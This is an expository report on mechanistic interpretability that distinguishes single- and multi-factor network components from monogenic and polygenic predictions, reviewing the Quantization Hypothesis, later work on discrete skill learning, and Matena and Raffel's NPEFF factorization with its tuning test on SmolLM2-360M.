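# Polygenic and single-factor components in neural networks

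## What does it mean for a component to carry one behavioural factor or several?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. A language model is a network trained this way to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work those rules out, mostly by dividing the network into parts and asking what each part does. A part sometimes seems to do one job, but often it seems to do several unrelated ones. Some researchers have borrowed the words "monogenic" and "polygenic" from genetics to describe how behaviour depends on what a network has learned, and these words can apply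 to two different questions.

### The parts that researchers study

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A component is any part of the network or its activations that someone singles out for study.

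The simplest choice of component is a neuron. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units researchers use to explain what networks do, defines a neuron as any single entry $a_i$ in a layer's list of activations. A neuron's state on a given input is therefore one number, high for some inputs and near zero for others. The survey mentions work by Bau and colleagues, who found that particular neurons in an image-generating network were responsible for trees or for windows, and confirmed this by forcing those neurons off or on.

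An attention head moves information from one token position to another. For example, it can move information about a name to the position of a pronoun that refers to it. Each head in a layer works independently and adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, which makes heads easy to check one by one. But each head outputs a list of numbers, so a single head could do more than one job.

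A direction in activations is a weighted mixture of neurons. Mueller and colleagues write it as

$$d = \alpha a_i + \beta a_j + \dots + b$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fix how much each neuron contributes and $b$ is an optional constant. With only two neurons one can draw this on paper: the neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes, each input puts a point somewhere on the sheet, and a direction is an arrow that may run diagonally. A neuron is then just an arrow that happens to lie along an axis. Researchers have removed or injected directions for concepts as narrow as typically female names or the Golden Gate Bridge. The drawback is that there are infinitely many directions, and the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nowhere in the network. Someone has to find them, usually by training a second, smaller model on the activations.

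A direction in the weights specifies a change to the model, such as raising one weight a little, lowering another twice as much, and leaving most of the others alone. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, treat such directions as parts of the model in their own right. Their main test model had 360 million weights, so a direction is a list of hundreds of millions of numbers, though they expect most of the entries to be negligible. Working with weights is worthwhile because they implement the network's mechanisms, together with the fixed architecture. Activations, the numbers that pass through the network, interact with those mechanisms but are not the mechanisms themselves, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

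### Why one job per part would help

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network as a cycle in which researchers split it into simpler parts, guess what each part does, test the guess, and go back if it fails. This is easier when each part does one thing, because a short description is then enough and removing the part should disturb only one behaviour. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) sketch the ideal case, an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve.

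Mueller and colleagues give an example where the difference matters in practice. A model that refuses a user's request may be relying on a concept of toxicity or merely on the mention of a demographic group, which often accompanies toxic text. The two kinds of refusal can look identical on a handful of test prompts, but only a refusal based on the concept of toxicity is likely to carry over safely to new situations. If a single component carried both factors, finding it active during the refusal would not show which one the model had relied on.

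Early work on image networks studied single neurons, with poor results. It did so partly because of the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the individual nerve cell is the basic unit of the nervous system. Sharkey and colleagues conclude from later studies that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers. A whole layer is too coarse a unit, and a single neuron or head often mixes several things. Some of what a model represents also appears to be spread across several heads or layers, so a single head or layer can be too small a unit.

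### Behavioural factors and features

A behavioural factor is a learned rule, skill or disposition that influences a model's output on a recognisable group of inputs. For example, Matena and Raffel gave a language model trivia questions and looked for groups of questions that the model processed in a similar way. The first four questions in one group were about the years in which Josef Stalin, General Franco, Shakespeare and Count Basie died.

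A natural name for the factor is "predict a year after a question about a death". Other groups in the same study were lukewarm film reviews ("falls somewhat short") and questions about losing weight fast, which generally belong under the topic "health". Factors can be more abstract. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) use "quanta" to mean the indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a model learns. They found a cluster of predictions in which a small language model continued a numerical sequence by adding one, whatever the numbers were.

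One factor can therefore act on many inputs. A component that matters for the questions about Stalin, Franco, Shakespeare and Count Basie may still carry only one factor, since one rule covers all four. A component counts as multi-factor only when it carries several independent factors, meaning that the model could have one without the others. Matena and Raffel define a behavioural factor slightly differently, as a part of the model that is important for processing a themed group of examples. That definition works for their purposes, but it merges the factor with its location. If the factor is the part, we can hardly ask how many factors one part carries, so this report uses "component" for the place in the model and "factor" for what the model has learned.

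A component carries a factor when changing the component changes the model's output on the inputs that the factor governs, in the way one would expect from the factor. The component need not hold the whole factor, which may be spread over several components. Correlation with the factor is not enough, because, as Mueller and colleagues warn, units of a network often correlate with a concept without affecting the output that the concept is supposed to explain.

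None of this gives a unique count of factors. "Predict a year after a question about a death" could be one rule or two, one for rulers and another for musicians. When Matena and Raffel allowed their method more factors, general factors tended to split into narrower versions. So a claim that a component carries one factor always depends on the level of detail chosen for counting.

A feature, unlike a factor, is a property of the input or of the model's own state that the network represents, often as a direction in activations. For example, "this question is about a death" is a feature, and answering such questions with a year is a factor that may use it. The same feature could also feed another factor, such as a tendency towards a sombre tone. Sharkey and colleagues note that "feature" has no satisfying formal definition, and that researchers often use "latent" instead for the directions that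 an automatic method has learned, because "feature" already has several meanings.

### Two questions from genetics

In genetics, a monogenic trait depends on a single gene. Michaud and colleagues give the example of cystic fibrosis. A polygenic trait, such as height or skin colour, depends on two or more genes, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's entry *Polygenic Trait*. *Genomics in Personalized Nutrition* reports that about 100 independent places in the genome contribute to the risk of type 2 diabetes, each with a small effect.

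Pleiotropy is the reverse, where one gene affects many traits. *A 2-step strategy for detecting pleiotropic effects on multiple longitudinal traits* opens with the standard example, phenylketonuria, in which a defect in the gene for a single enzyme leads to intellectual disability, eczema and abnormal skin pigment. Phenylketonuria is a single-gene disease, and the gene responsible is pleiotropic, so a trait with only one cause can share that cause with other traits.

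Pleiotropy is common. Xu, Yang and Pei (2022), in *Genetic Pleiotropy in Complex Traits and Diseases*, cite an analysis of more than 4,000 genome-wide studies that found it in 63% of genes and 31% of single-letter variants. It occurs in both polygenic and single-gene traits. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* compared highly pleiotropic genes behind complex traits with those behind Mendelian (single-gene) traits and found them strikingly similar, for example in how many other proteins their products interact with. So Mitchell and Cheney (2024), who liken the genome to a neural network in *The Genomic Code*, list "many variants or only a few" and "specific traits or many" as separate questions about how a trait is built.

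The same separation holds for a trained network, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model reads "In which year did Josef Stalin die?", and answering with some year, right or wrong, depends only on the rule "predict a year after a question about a death". Answering "1953" also requires a stored fact about Stalin. Two networks could have both behaviours but store the year rule differently. In one network, the rule is in component A, which does nothing else. In the other, it is in component B, which also carries an unrelated rule for continuing numbered lists.

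| | Answering with some year (one factor behind the behaviour) | Answering "1953" (two factors behind the behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| **Component A** (one factor in the component) | Without A, the model no longer answers with a year. Nothing else changes. | Without A, the model still has the fact about Stalin but may reply with a place or a cause of death. Numbered lists are fine. |
| **Component B** (two factors in the component) | Without B, the model no longer answers with a year, and its numbered lists go wrong as well. | Without B, the fact about Stalin survives, but the reply may not be a year, and numbered lists go wrong as well. |

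The table assumes that no other part of the network compensates for the missing component, but Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers remove one attention head, others sometimes do.

The number of factors a component carries affects what else breaks when the component is removed. It is separate from the number of factors a prediction depends on. The answer "1953", for example, can depend on one factor that favours years in general and another that favours that particular year. Finding both factors doesn't show that any single component carries more than one, because each factor could have its own component. Equally, finding a component that carries several factors doesn't show that a prediction depends on all of them, because the component may contribute only one to that prediction.

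### What "polygenic component" can mean

Michaud and colleagues introduced the word "polygenic" to machine learning to describe predictions that benefit from more than one quantum, or learned skill. In their analogy, the skill corresponds to the gene and the prediction to the trait, but nothing corresponds to a neuron or a direction.

The word "polygenic" becomes ambiguous when it describes a part of the network rather than a prediction. Matena and Raffel write of "polygenic factors", meaning factors that take part in a polygenic behaviour, and they designed their method so that each component it finds represents one factor. In that sense, a "polygenic component" would contain a single factor that shares its influence over some behaviour with others. A reader new to the phrase will more likely take it to mean a component that contains several factors, like component B in the table. These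 readings are close to opposites, and the same data could support one and refute the other.

The terms *single-factor component* and *multi-factor component* avoid the problem because they refer only to what is in the component. "Monogenic" and "polygenic" can then keep their original use, which is to describe behaviours. The genetic counterpart of "multi-factor" is "pleiotropic", with the component in the role of the gene, but interpretability researchers rarely use that word and have their own term, "polysemantic".

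### Polysemanticity and superposition

A component is polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to cats and to the fronts of cars. Mueller and colleagues consider attention heads to be almost always polysemantic, but according to *Toy Models of Superposition*, neurons that respond to only one kind of input often occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in the brain "mixed selectivity".

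A neuron is called polysemantic when it is observed to respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, such as cats and car fronts. The word "seemingly" matters because the inputs might share a subtle visual property that people have no name for, in which case the neuron would be responding to one thing. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* describes this as possible but less likely than several features using the same neuron.

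Superposition is one explanation for why a neuron responds to several features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes this as $m \gg d$, with $m$ features in a space of $d$ dimensions. Some neurons must then respond to more than one feature. But this can also happen without superposition. For example, two features in a two-neuron layer could lie along the two diagonals, so that each neuron responds to both features even though there is a dimension for each.

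Polysemanticity does not show that a component carries several behavioural factors. It concerns the inputs that excite a component, while a factor is defined by its influence on the output. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the rest of the network might use only its response to cats. A neuron that responded only to questions about deaths would not look polysemantic, but it might push the model both towards answering with a year and towards a sombre tone. These are two factors if the model could have learned either without the other.

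## Does a single prediction rest on one learned factor or on many?

The terms "monogenic" and "polygenic" entered machine learning through an attempt to explain why larger models do better. A model's loss on a prediction is zero if it gave the token that actually came next a probability of 1, and grows as that probability shrinks. The average loss over a lot of text falls smoothly as researchers add parameters (weights) or training data, yet particular abilities often appear suddenly at some size. Michaud and colleagues proposed that both patterns arise because models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and larger models learn more of them. A quantum is a behavioural factor with the added assumption that a model has either learned it completely or not at all.

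### The Quantization Hypothesis

The hypothesis consists of three claims. First, many prediction problems break down into a countable set of quanta, and a model's performance depends only on which of them it has learned. Second, some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness, and a larger network gets further down the same list. Third, the frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law. If $k$ is a quantum's place in the list, the probability that a randomly chosen prediction benefits from it is

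$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

so a few quanta matter all the time and a very long tail of them matters rarely.

To get from frequencies to loss, Michaud and colleagues assume that every prediction is monogenic, meaning that it relies on at most one quantum. Suppose predictions that need a given quantum have an average loss of $b$ before the model learns it and a lower loss of $a$ afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has loss $a$ wherever one of those is needed and $b$ everywhere else:

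$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ normalizes the probabilities so that they add up to one, and the approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The reducible part of the loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of learned quanta removes about a quarter of it. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size $N$, so the reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If learning each quantum instead takes a fixed number of examples, it falls with training set size $D$ as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

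The monogenic assumption simplifies the sum, but the power law doesn't depend on it. If a prediction can use any number of quanta, and each quantum lowers the loss by an amount that doesn't depend on what else the model has learned, then the average reductions add and the average loss still falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. A smooth power law in the average loss is therefore no evidence about whether individual predictions are monogenic. Testing that requires examining the predictions themselves.

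### A task built to be monogenic

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on multitask sparse parity, an artificial task whose quanta they knew in advance. The input is a string of bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own fixed set of 3 positions among the remaining 100 bits, and the answer is whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The network must learn the positions from examples. Knowing one subtask's positions doesn't give the answer to another, so every prediction is monogenic by construction. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

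On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped abruptly. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly. The same thing happened when the experimenters varied the amount of data or the network width instead of the training time. Each subtask had a rough threshold below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded.

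The results matched the theory's general picture better than its exact predictions. The theory predicted that a subtask half as common would take twice as long to learn, but it took about 1.75 times as long. As a result, the average loss fell faster with training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The experiment still shows that average loss can fall smoothly even when each subtask is learned abruptly. It can't show that language learning works this way, because the task was designed to consist of discrete subtasks.

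### Loss curves of single tokens

For language, Michaud and colleagues used seven models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same collection of text. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to numbers and back. The researchers recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smaller models fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the trend, and they excluded it from the estimate.

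They could then plot the loss on a single token in its context against model size. If the hypothesis is right, the loss on a monogenic token should be high in every model too small to have learned the relevant quantum, and low in every larger one. The loss on a polygenic token should fall at several sizes, as larger models learn more of the relevant quanta. Michaud and colleagues examined many of these curves and found some sharp drops, but on most tokens the loss fell at several sizes. They concluded that most tokens are probably polygenic, to varying degrees.

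Losses were also distributed differently on language than on sparse parity, where a network has either solved a subtask or is guessing, so losses cluster at two values. The Pythia losses did not form two groups. Values near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average. A model in which every quantum lowers a prediction's loss from the same $b$ to the same $a$ is too simple to describe this distribution.

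Even if the hypothesis is entirely correct, a sharp drop could also come from several quanta, which would make the prediction polygenic. Each of the seven models is on average more than two and a half times as large as the one before, so any quanta learned between two neighbouring sizes will look like one drop. Michaud and colleagues accept a similar point about whole benchmark tasks, where a sudden improvement could come from one quantum or from several that are close together in the list.

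### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Loss curves give no indication of what the quanta are. To find out, Michaud and colleagues developed a method they call "quanta discovery from gradients". A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, giving how much the loss on a prediction would change if someone nudged that weight. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each token in the sample.
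2. Rescale every gradient to the same length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Measure the angle between the gradients of every pair of tokens, and record how similar they are in a large table.
4. Run a standard algorithm, spectral clustering, which divides the tokens into a preset number of groups so that tokens with similar gradients end up together.

If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, the loss on both should be sensitive to the same weights. Many of the 400 groups of predictions had a recognisable theme. In a small model trained on children's stories, one group consisted of predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another of predictions of the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day". Most groups involved a single predicted token, though usually for a coherent reason and not just because the output was the same.

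This procedure puts every token in exactly one group. A token whose prediction depends on three quanta has a gradient that mixes all three, and the algorithm still has to file it somewhere. The method therefore assumes monogenic predictions, which Michaud and colleagues call a "likely unrealistic" assumption, and which their own loss curves contradict for most tokens. (Matena and Raffel's later method, non-negative per-example Fisher factorization or NPEFF, lets one prediction draw on several factors.)

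They used only 10,000 tokens on which the model had a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the correct token a probability of more than 90%. They chose low-loss tokens because a model that gets a token wrong may have no mechanism for predicting it, which would leave nothing to group by, and because they guessed that these tokens were more likely to be monogenic. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a repeated phrase from earlier in the text, since these were very common and the method grouped them badly. They ran the method only on the smallest Pythia model because the computation it needs rises steeply with the size of the model and the sample. The groups are therefore examples of skills in a small model on easy tokens, and they can't be used to estimate how common monogenic predictions are.

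If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law for $p_k$, which allows one numerical check. The exponent of 0.083 from the loss curve implies a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot of group size against rank. The measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more, so they count this as rough agreement.

I would be wrong to call that a strong test, since any slope between about −0.88 and −1.28 would have passed.

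On sparse parity, where the true slope is −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1, an error of 0.3 in the opposite direction. Word frequencies could also explain a slope near −1. In English they follow a power law of roughly that steepness, and since most groups involve a single predicted token, group sizes may partly reflect how common those tokens are.

### Other explanations for the curves

Gradual curves would also appear if there were no discrete factors and larger models simply got a little better at everything. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. Enough small steps, placed freely, can imitate any falling curve, so a gradual curve shows that a prediction is polygenic only if one already assumes that models learn in discrete units, or quanta.

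The two explanations can be distinguished if the individual steps in the loss are visible. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, observed these steps on a version of sparse parity in which each of 32 tasks needs two quanta, one private to the task and one shared with other tasks. The answer is 0 only if both parts equal 1. A network that has learned one part can determine the answer whenever that part is 0 but can only match chance when it is 1, so its average loss should be half a bit. In the example they show, the loss dropped to about half a bit when the network learned the private part, stayed there, and collapsed when it learned the shared part. A prediction that rests on two factors can therefore produce two separate drops in loss, provided that the measurements are frequent enough to show them. Seven model sizes are far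 too few to reveal these drops in ordinary text.

Sharp drops in a curve might be noise, because each Pythia size is a single training run. Runs differ by chance, since a random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. To test this, Michaud and colleagues suggested training several models of each size and checking whether the average across seeds fell smoothly.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, ran an experiment of this kind on whole tasks rather than single tokens. They trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that did well. The average across seeds rose fairly smoothly because the share of successful runs grew with size. On a similar counting task, performance jumped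 suddenly with scale for some seeds and improved steadily for others.

The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause it. They also found it in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 different random ways and trained each version further on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. Some versions learned to answer in the required format and others didn't, while their losses on general text formed a single smooth cluster.

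These results mean that the test Michaud and colleagues suggested would not settle the matter, because the average across seeds can be smooth even though each run has either learned the skill or failed to. Settling it requires looking at how the runs are distributed. The results also weaken the idea of a fixed list, because the size at which a run acquires a skill depends partly on luck.

Even a jump in performance that recurs in every run needn't mean that the model has just learned a single factor. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually build up several internal features with no visible effect on performance, and then suddenly master the whole task. A smooth process can also look abrupt for purely mathematical reasons. In a simplified network that Nam and colleagues analysed in 2024, and that *Position* (2025) summarises, the strength of each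 skill follows an S-shaped curve during training, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Nothing in the equations is discrete, so describing a skill as "learned or not learned" only approximates the steep part of the curve.

### Discrete skills in later work

The best support from English text comes from Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They split the changes in loss during training along different directions in weight space, and grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. Some groups showed sudden improvements that matched recognisable abilities but were not visible in the overall loss curve. Following one model through training also avoids the problem of comparing separately trained models of different sizes. The results show that breakthroughs are common, but not that all learning consists of them.

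*In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports that a small transformer trained on algebra puzzles had both single-factor and polygenic components. The ability to copy facts from earlier in the puzzle arrived with a sharp drop in loss. Later abilities, such as ruling out wrong answers, emerged gradually and together, apparently because they build on copying. The same stages recurred across random seeds, which is hard to explain as noise.

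That kind of dependence is a problem for the original hypothesis, which treats quanta as independent and orders them by frequency alone. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises this objection and adds that researchers can identify quanta only after training, often without finding a skill that people would recognise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which shares three authors with the original paper, keeps the discrete skills but changes how they are learned. It reports that the original model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training, the same error that appeared on sparse parity.

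Minniti and colleagues replace the fixed list with a network of prerequisites. In their theory, the time needed to learn a quantum depends on how many examples use it and on how hard it is to learn given what the model has already learned. They also found that how often tasks appear in the training data can change the order in which networks learn them. When a composite task was only slightly more common than the simpler task it builds on, networks learned the simpler one first. When composite tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them before the simpler ones, which suggests that they found a way to do the composite tasks without first learning the simpler ones. If so, the same behaviour could be monogenic in one network and polygenic in another, and we could not tell which by studying the task alone.

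Minniti and colleagues also tried to count the factors behind particular predictions. They trained a three-layer transformer to turn digits into English number names, extracted 13 candidate quanta from its training history, and built a simplified model out of them. The simplified model chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. Five of the quanta were active when it predicted "forty" in the name of 346. That prediction is polygenic, even though the network is very small and its task very simple. But the count comes from the simplified model, and Minniti and colleagues say that it remains to be checked whether interventions on such a model reflect mechanisms in the original. Their method also treats each quantum as either on or off for a given prediction, so it could not detect one that was partly active.

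The hypothesis is still in use. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses it to motivate a formula for how loss depends on model size and data together, but the derivation assumes discrete skills and so adds no evidence for them. Abrupt learning of some skills is now well documented in small networks, and there are signs of it in models of English. The stronger claim, that everything a language model learns comes in such pieces, is still a conjecture, and Minniti and colleagues list skills that develop gradually among the cases their theory may not cover. Even so, most predictions in ordinary text are probably polygenic in the broad sense of depending on several learned factors, since continuing a conversation between two physicists requires grammar as well as physics. The gradual loss curves are consistent with this, but they can't establish how many factors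 there are or where the boundaries between them lie.

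## How can the factors behind a prediction be separated, and how was that tested?

Matena and Raffel designed NPEFF to separate several factors behind the same prediction, which gradient clustering cannot do. They posted the method in 2023, and the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published a revised version in 2026. The results below come from the revised version, and most concern SmolLM2-360M, a language model from 2024.

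### Writing a prediction as a sum of factors

For an input $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. If someone changes the weights by a small amount $\delta$, these probabilities shift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far: it is zero if they stay the same and grows as they move apart. For small changes,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$$

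where $F(x)$ is the per-example Fisher matrix:

$$F(x)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,g_y\,g_y^\top,\qquad g_y=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $g_y$ is the gradient of the log-probability of answer $y$, and $g_yg_y^\top$ is a square table with a row and a column for every weight. $F(x)$ is the average of these tables over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. It therefore includes influences on answers that the model nearly gave, which the gradient for a single answer can miss.

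With 360 million weights, $F(x)$ has about $10^{17}$ entries, too many to store. Matena and Raffel keep only the gradients, from which the matrix can be computed, and compress each one with a random projection. This replaces the gradient with a much shorter list of random sums of its entries, which roughly preserves lengths and angles. In their tests on film reviews, 1,024 numbers per gradient worked about as well as 65,536. The method is still slow. On a task with 151 possible answers, each example took about 8 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1.6 seconds for a single gradient. At that rate, 20,000 examples take almost two days.

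The factorization then looks for a set of directions in the weights that can reproduce the matrices of all the examples. If $F_i$ is the matrix for example $i$, rescaled so that every example has the same overall size, then

$$F_i\approx\sum_{j=1}^{C}W_{ij}\,h_jh_j^\top,\qquad W_{ij}\ge 0$$

Each $h_j$ is a direction in the weights, and this is what "component" means in NPEFF. All examples share the same components, but each example has its own coefficients $W_{ij}$, which give the importance of component $j$ for example $i$. Putting this sum into the first formula gives, up to the rescaling,

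$$\mathrm{KL}_i\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j W_{ij}\,(h_j^\top\delta)^2$$

A weight change disturbs a prediction to the extent that it moves along directions with large coefficients for that prediction. The question about Stalin's death could have large coefficients for two components, one that favours years and one that handles Soviet leaders. Because the coefficients can't be negative, components never cancel each other in the sum. The sign of $h_j$ doesn't affect $h_jh_j^\top$, so a component identifies which weights matter but not which answer they favour.

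An algorithm finds the components by starting from random values and improving the coefficients and directions in turn. The researchers chose the number of components, $C$, in advance, using 512 for two of their tasks and 2,048 for the other two.

The sum is only an approximation, and with two possible answers it has a particular weakness. Raising the probability of one answer lowers that of the other, so both gradients lie along the same line and $F_i$ is just $vv^\top$ for some direction $v$. Suppose $v$ is an equal mixture of two perpendicular factors, $v=(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

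$$vv^\top=\tfrac12h_1h_1^\top+\tfrac12h_2h_2^\top+\tfrac12\left(h_1h_2^\top+h_2h_1^\top\right)$$

Separate components for $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot reproduce the part in brackets, which accounts for half of the matrix's squared size, but a single component equal to $v$ would reproduce the whole matrix. If two factors often occur together in the same proportions, the algorithm can therefore get a better fit by learning their mixture than by learning each factor separately. On film reviews, 512 components left about 40% of the squared size unexplained.

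### The tuning test

Matena and Raffel used four tasks. In SST2, the model decides whether a phrase from a film review is positive or negative. In Yahoo Answers Topics, it assigns a question to one of 10 topics. In CLINC150, it picks the intent behind a request to a digital assistant, such as "freeze account", from 151 options. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with no fixed list of answers.

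To check whether the components looked like parts of polygenic behaviour, they took the 16 examples with the highest coefficients for each component. A component is prediction-tuned if the model gave the same answer to all 16, and label-tuned if all 16 have the same correct answer. They excluded components with fewer than 16 examples. For gradient clusters, they used the 16 examples closest to the cluster's centre.

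If every prediction depended on a single factor, all components should be prediction-tuned, because nothing would interfere with the answer that factor supports. If predictions depend on several factors, some will usually determine the answer, while stronger factors will often override others. Matena and Raffel therefore expect a mixture of tuned and untuned components in this second case. They consider components that are label-tuned but not prediction-tuned the clearest sign of polygenic behaviour.

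A made-up example shows how such a component could arise. Suppose one factor makes the model more likely to count disappointed phrases as negative, and another makes it count any mention of a famous actor as positive. The factors' contributions add up to the log-odds of "negative", so the model answers "negative" when the total is above zero.

| Top 16 reviews for the disappointment factor | Disappointment | Famous actor | Probability of "negative" | Prediction | Correct label |
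|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 that mention no actor | +2 | 0 | 88% | Negative | Negative |
| 5 that mention a famous actor | +2 | −3 | 27% | Positive | Negative |

All 16 reviews are negative, but the model classifies five of them as positive. The component for disappointment is label-tuned rather than prediction-tuned, even though it pushes the model towards the right answer every time.

The next table gives the results for SmolLM2-360M. The first number in each cell is the percentage of components that were prediction-tuned, and the second is the percentage that were label-tuned but not prediction-tuned. TriviaQA has only the first number because it has no fixed labels.

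| Method | SST2 | Yahoo Answers | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 69.1 / 15.0 | 35.7 / 1.9 | 22.9 / 20.5 | 27.4 |
| NPEFF on gradients only | 69.5 / 14.6 | 94.7 / 0.34 | 87.1 / 1.8 | 85.7 |
| Gradient clustering | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.0 | 96.9 / 0.0 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 10.2 / 0.98 | 6.3 / 1.0 | 3.5 / 6.3 | 2.1 |
| SVD of gradients | 19.9 / 1.4 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 9.4 / 0.2 | 5.6 |
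| SVD of activations | 11.3 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.2 |

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as sums of learned directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method, finds the main directions along which a set of lists varies. Of the methods compared, NPEFF has the highest share of components tuned to labels but not predictions on all three labeled tasks. Its lead on Yahoo Answers is small, at about 39 of 2,048 components against about 20 for the sparse autoencoder.

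The gradient-only variant of NPEFF reduces computation by replacing $F(x)$ with the table for the model's chosen answer. It resembles the "empirical Fisher", an optimization shortcut that uses only the gradient for the correct answer. Kunstner, Hennig and Balles (2019) found in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation* that this shortcut can lead to worse training steps than ordinary gradient descent. For NPEFF, the damage depends on the number of possible answers. With two answers, the single gradient determines $F(x)$ up to scale, which explains why the variant does about as well as the full method on SST2. With 151 answers, the share of components tuned to labels but not predictions drops from 20.5% with the full method to 1.8% with the variant. Even estimating $F(x)$ from a random sample of answers cut the share to 11.3%, because a sample can miss the correct answer when the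 model gives it a low probability.

The pattern was similar in two other models on SST2 and Yahoo Answers. In SmolLM2-1.7B, which is almost five times as large, 20.9% of NPEFF components on SST2 and 1.4% on Yahoo Answers were tuned to labels but not predictions, compared with 0.8% and 0.9% for sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 Medium, an older model from another family, the figures were 16.0% and 4.3% for NPEFF and 3.9% and 2.5% for sparse autoencoders. For gradient clustering, the figure was zero in both models on both datasets.

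### What the test can and cannot detect

A component can be tuned to labels but not predictions only if the model gets some of the component's top examples wrong. If the model made no mistakes, labels and predictions would be identical, and every method would score zero no matter how many factors were behind each answer. SmolLM2-360M suited the test because it classified only 63.8% of the SST2 phrases correctly. The same test would find much less in a stronger model. It also misses factors that agree with each other, such as the two behind the answer "1953", because they create no mismatch between labels and predictions.

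The zeros for gradient clustering are weaker evidence than they look. Matena and Raffel acknowledge that putting each example in one group essentially guarantees monogenic results. A second problem arises on two-answer tasks, where the gradient of the predicted answer's log-probability reverses direction when the prediction flips from positive to negative. Two reviews that depend on exactly the same weights then have opposite gradients if the model labels one positive and the other negative, and a method that groups gradients by direction will separate them. NPEFF ignores the sign, so it can keep them together. That difference alone could produce many of the mismatches on SST2, even if every prediction had only one factor. A better comparison would assign each example to one group based on its Fisher matrix, so that the only difference from NPEFF was the number of factors allowed per example.

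A general bias could also produce these components. Suppose the model adds one unit of log-odds towards "positive" for every review, and disappointed wording pushes the other way by half a unit to two units. Even if the top 16 examples were all negative, the model would still call the mildly disappointed ones positive. Here a general bias opposes one specific factor, which is a much less interesting kind of polygeny than several specific factors competing. There are signs of such a bias in SST2. Matena and Raffel report that many components were tuned to both a label and a prediction, but that the two often differed, meaning the model gave the same wrong answer to all 16 examples.

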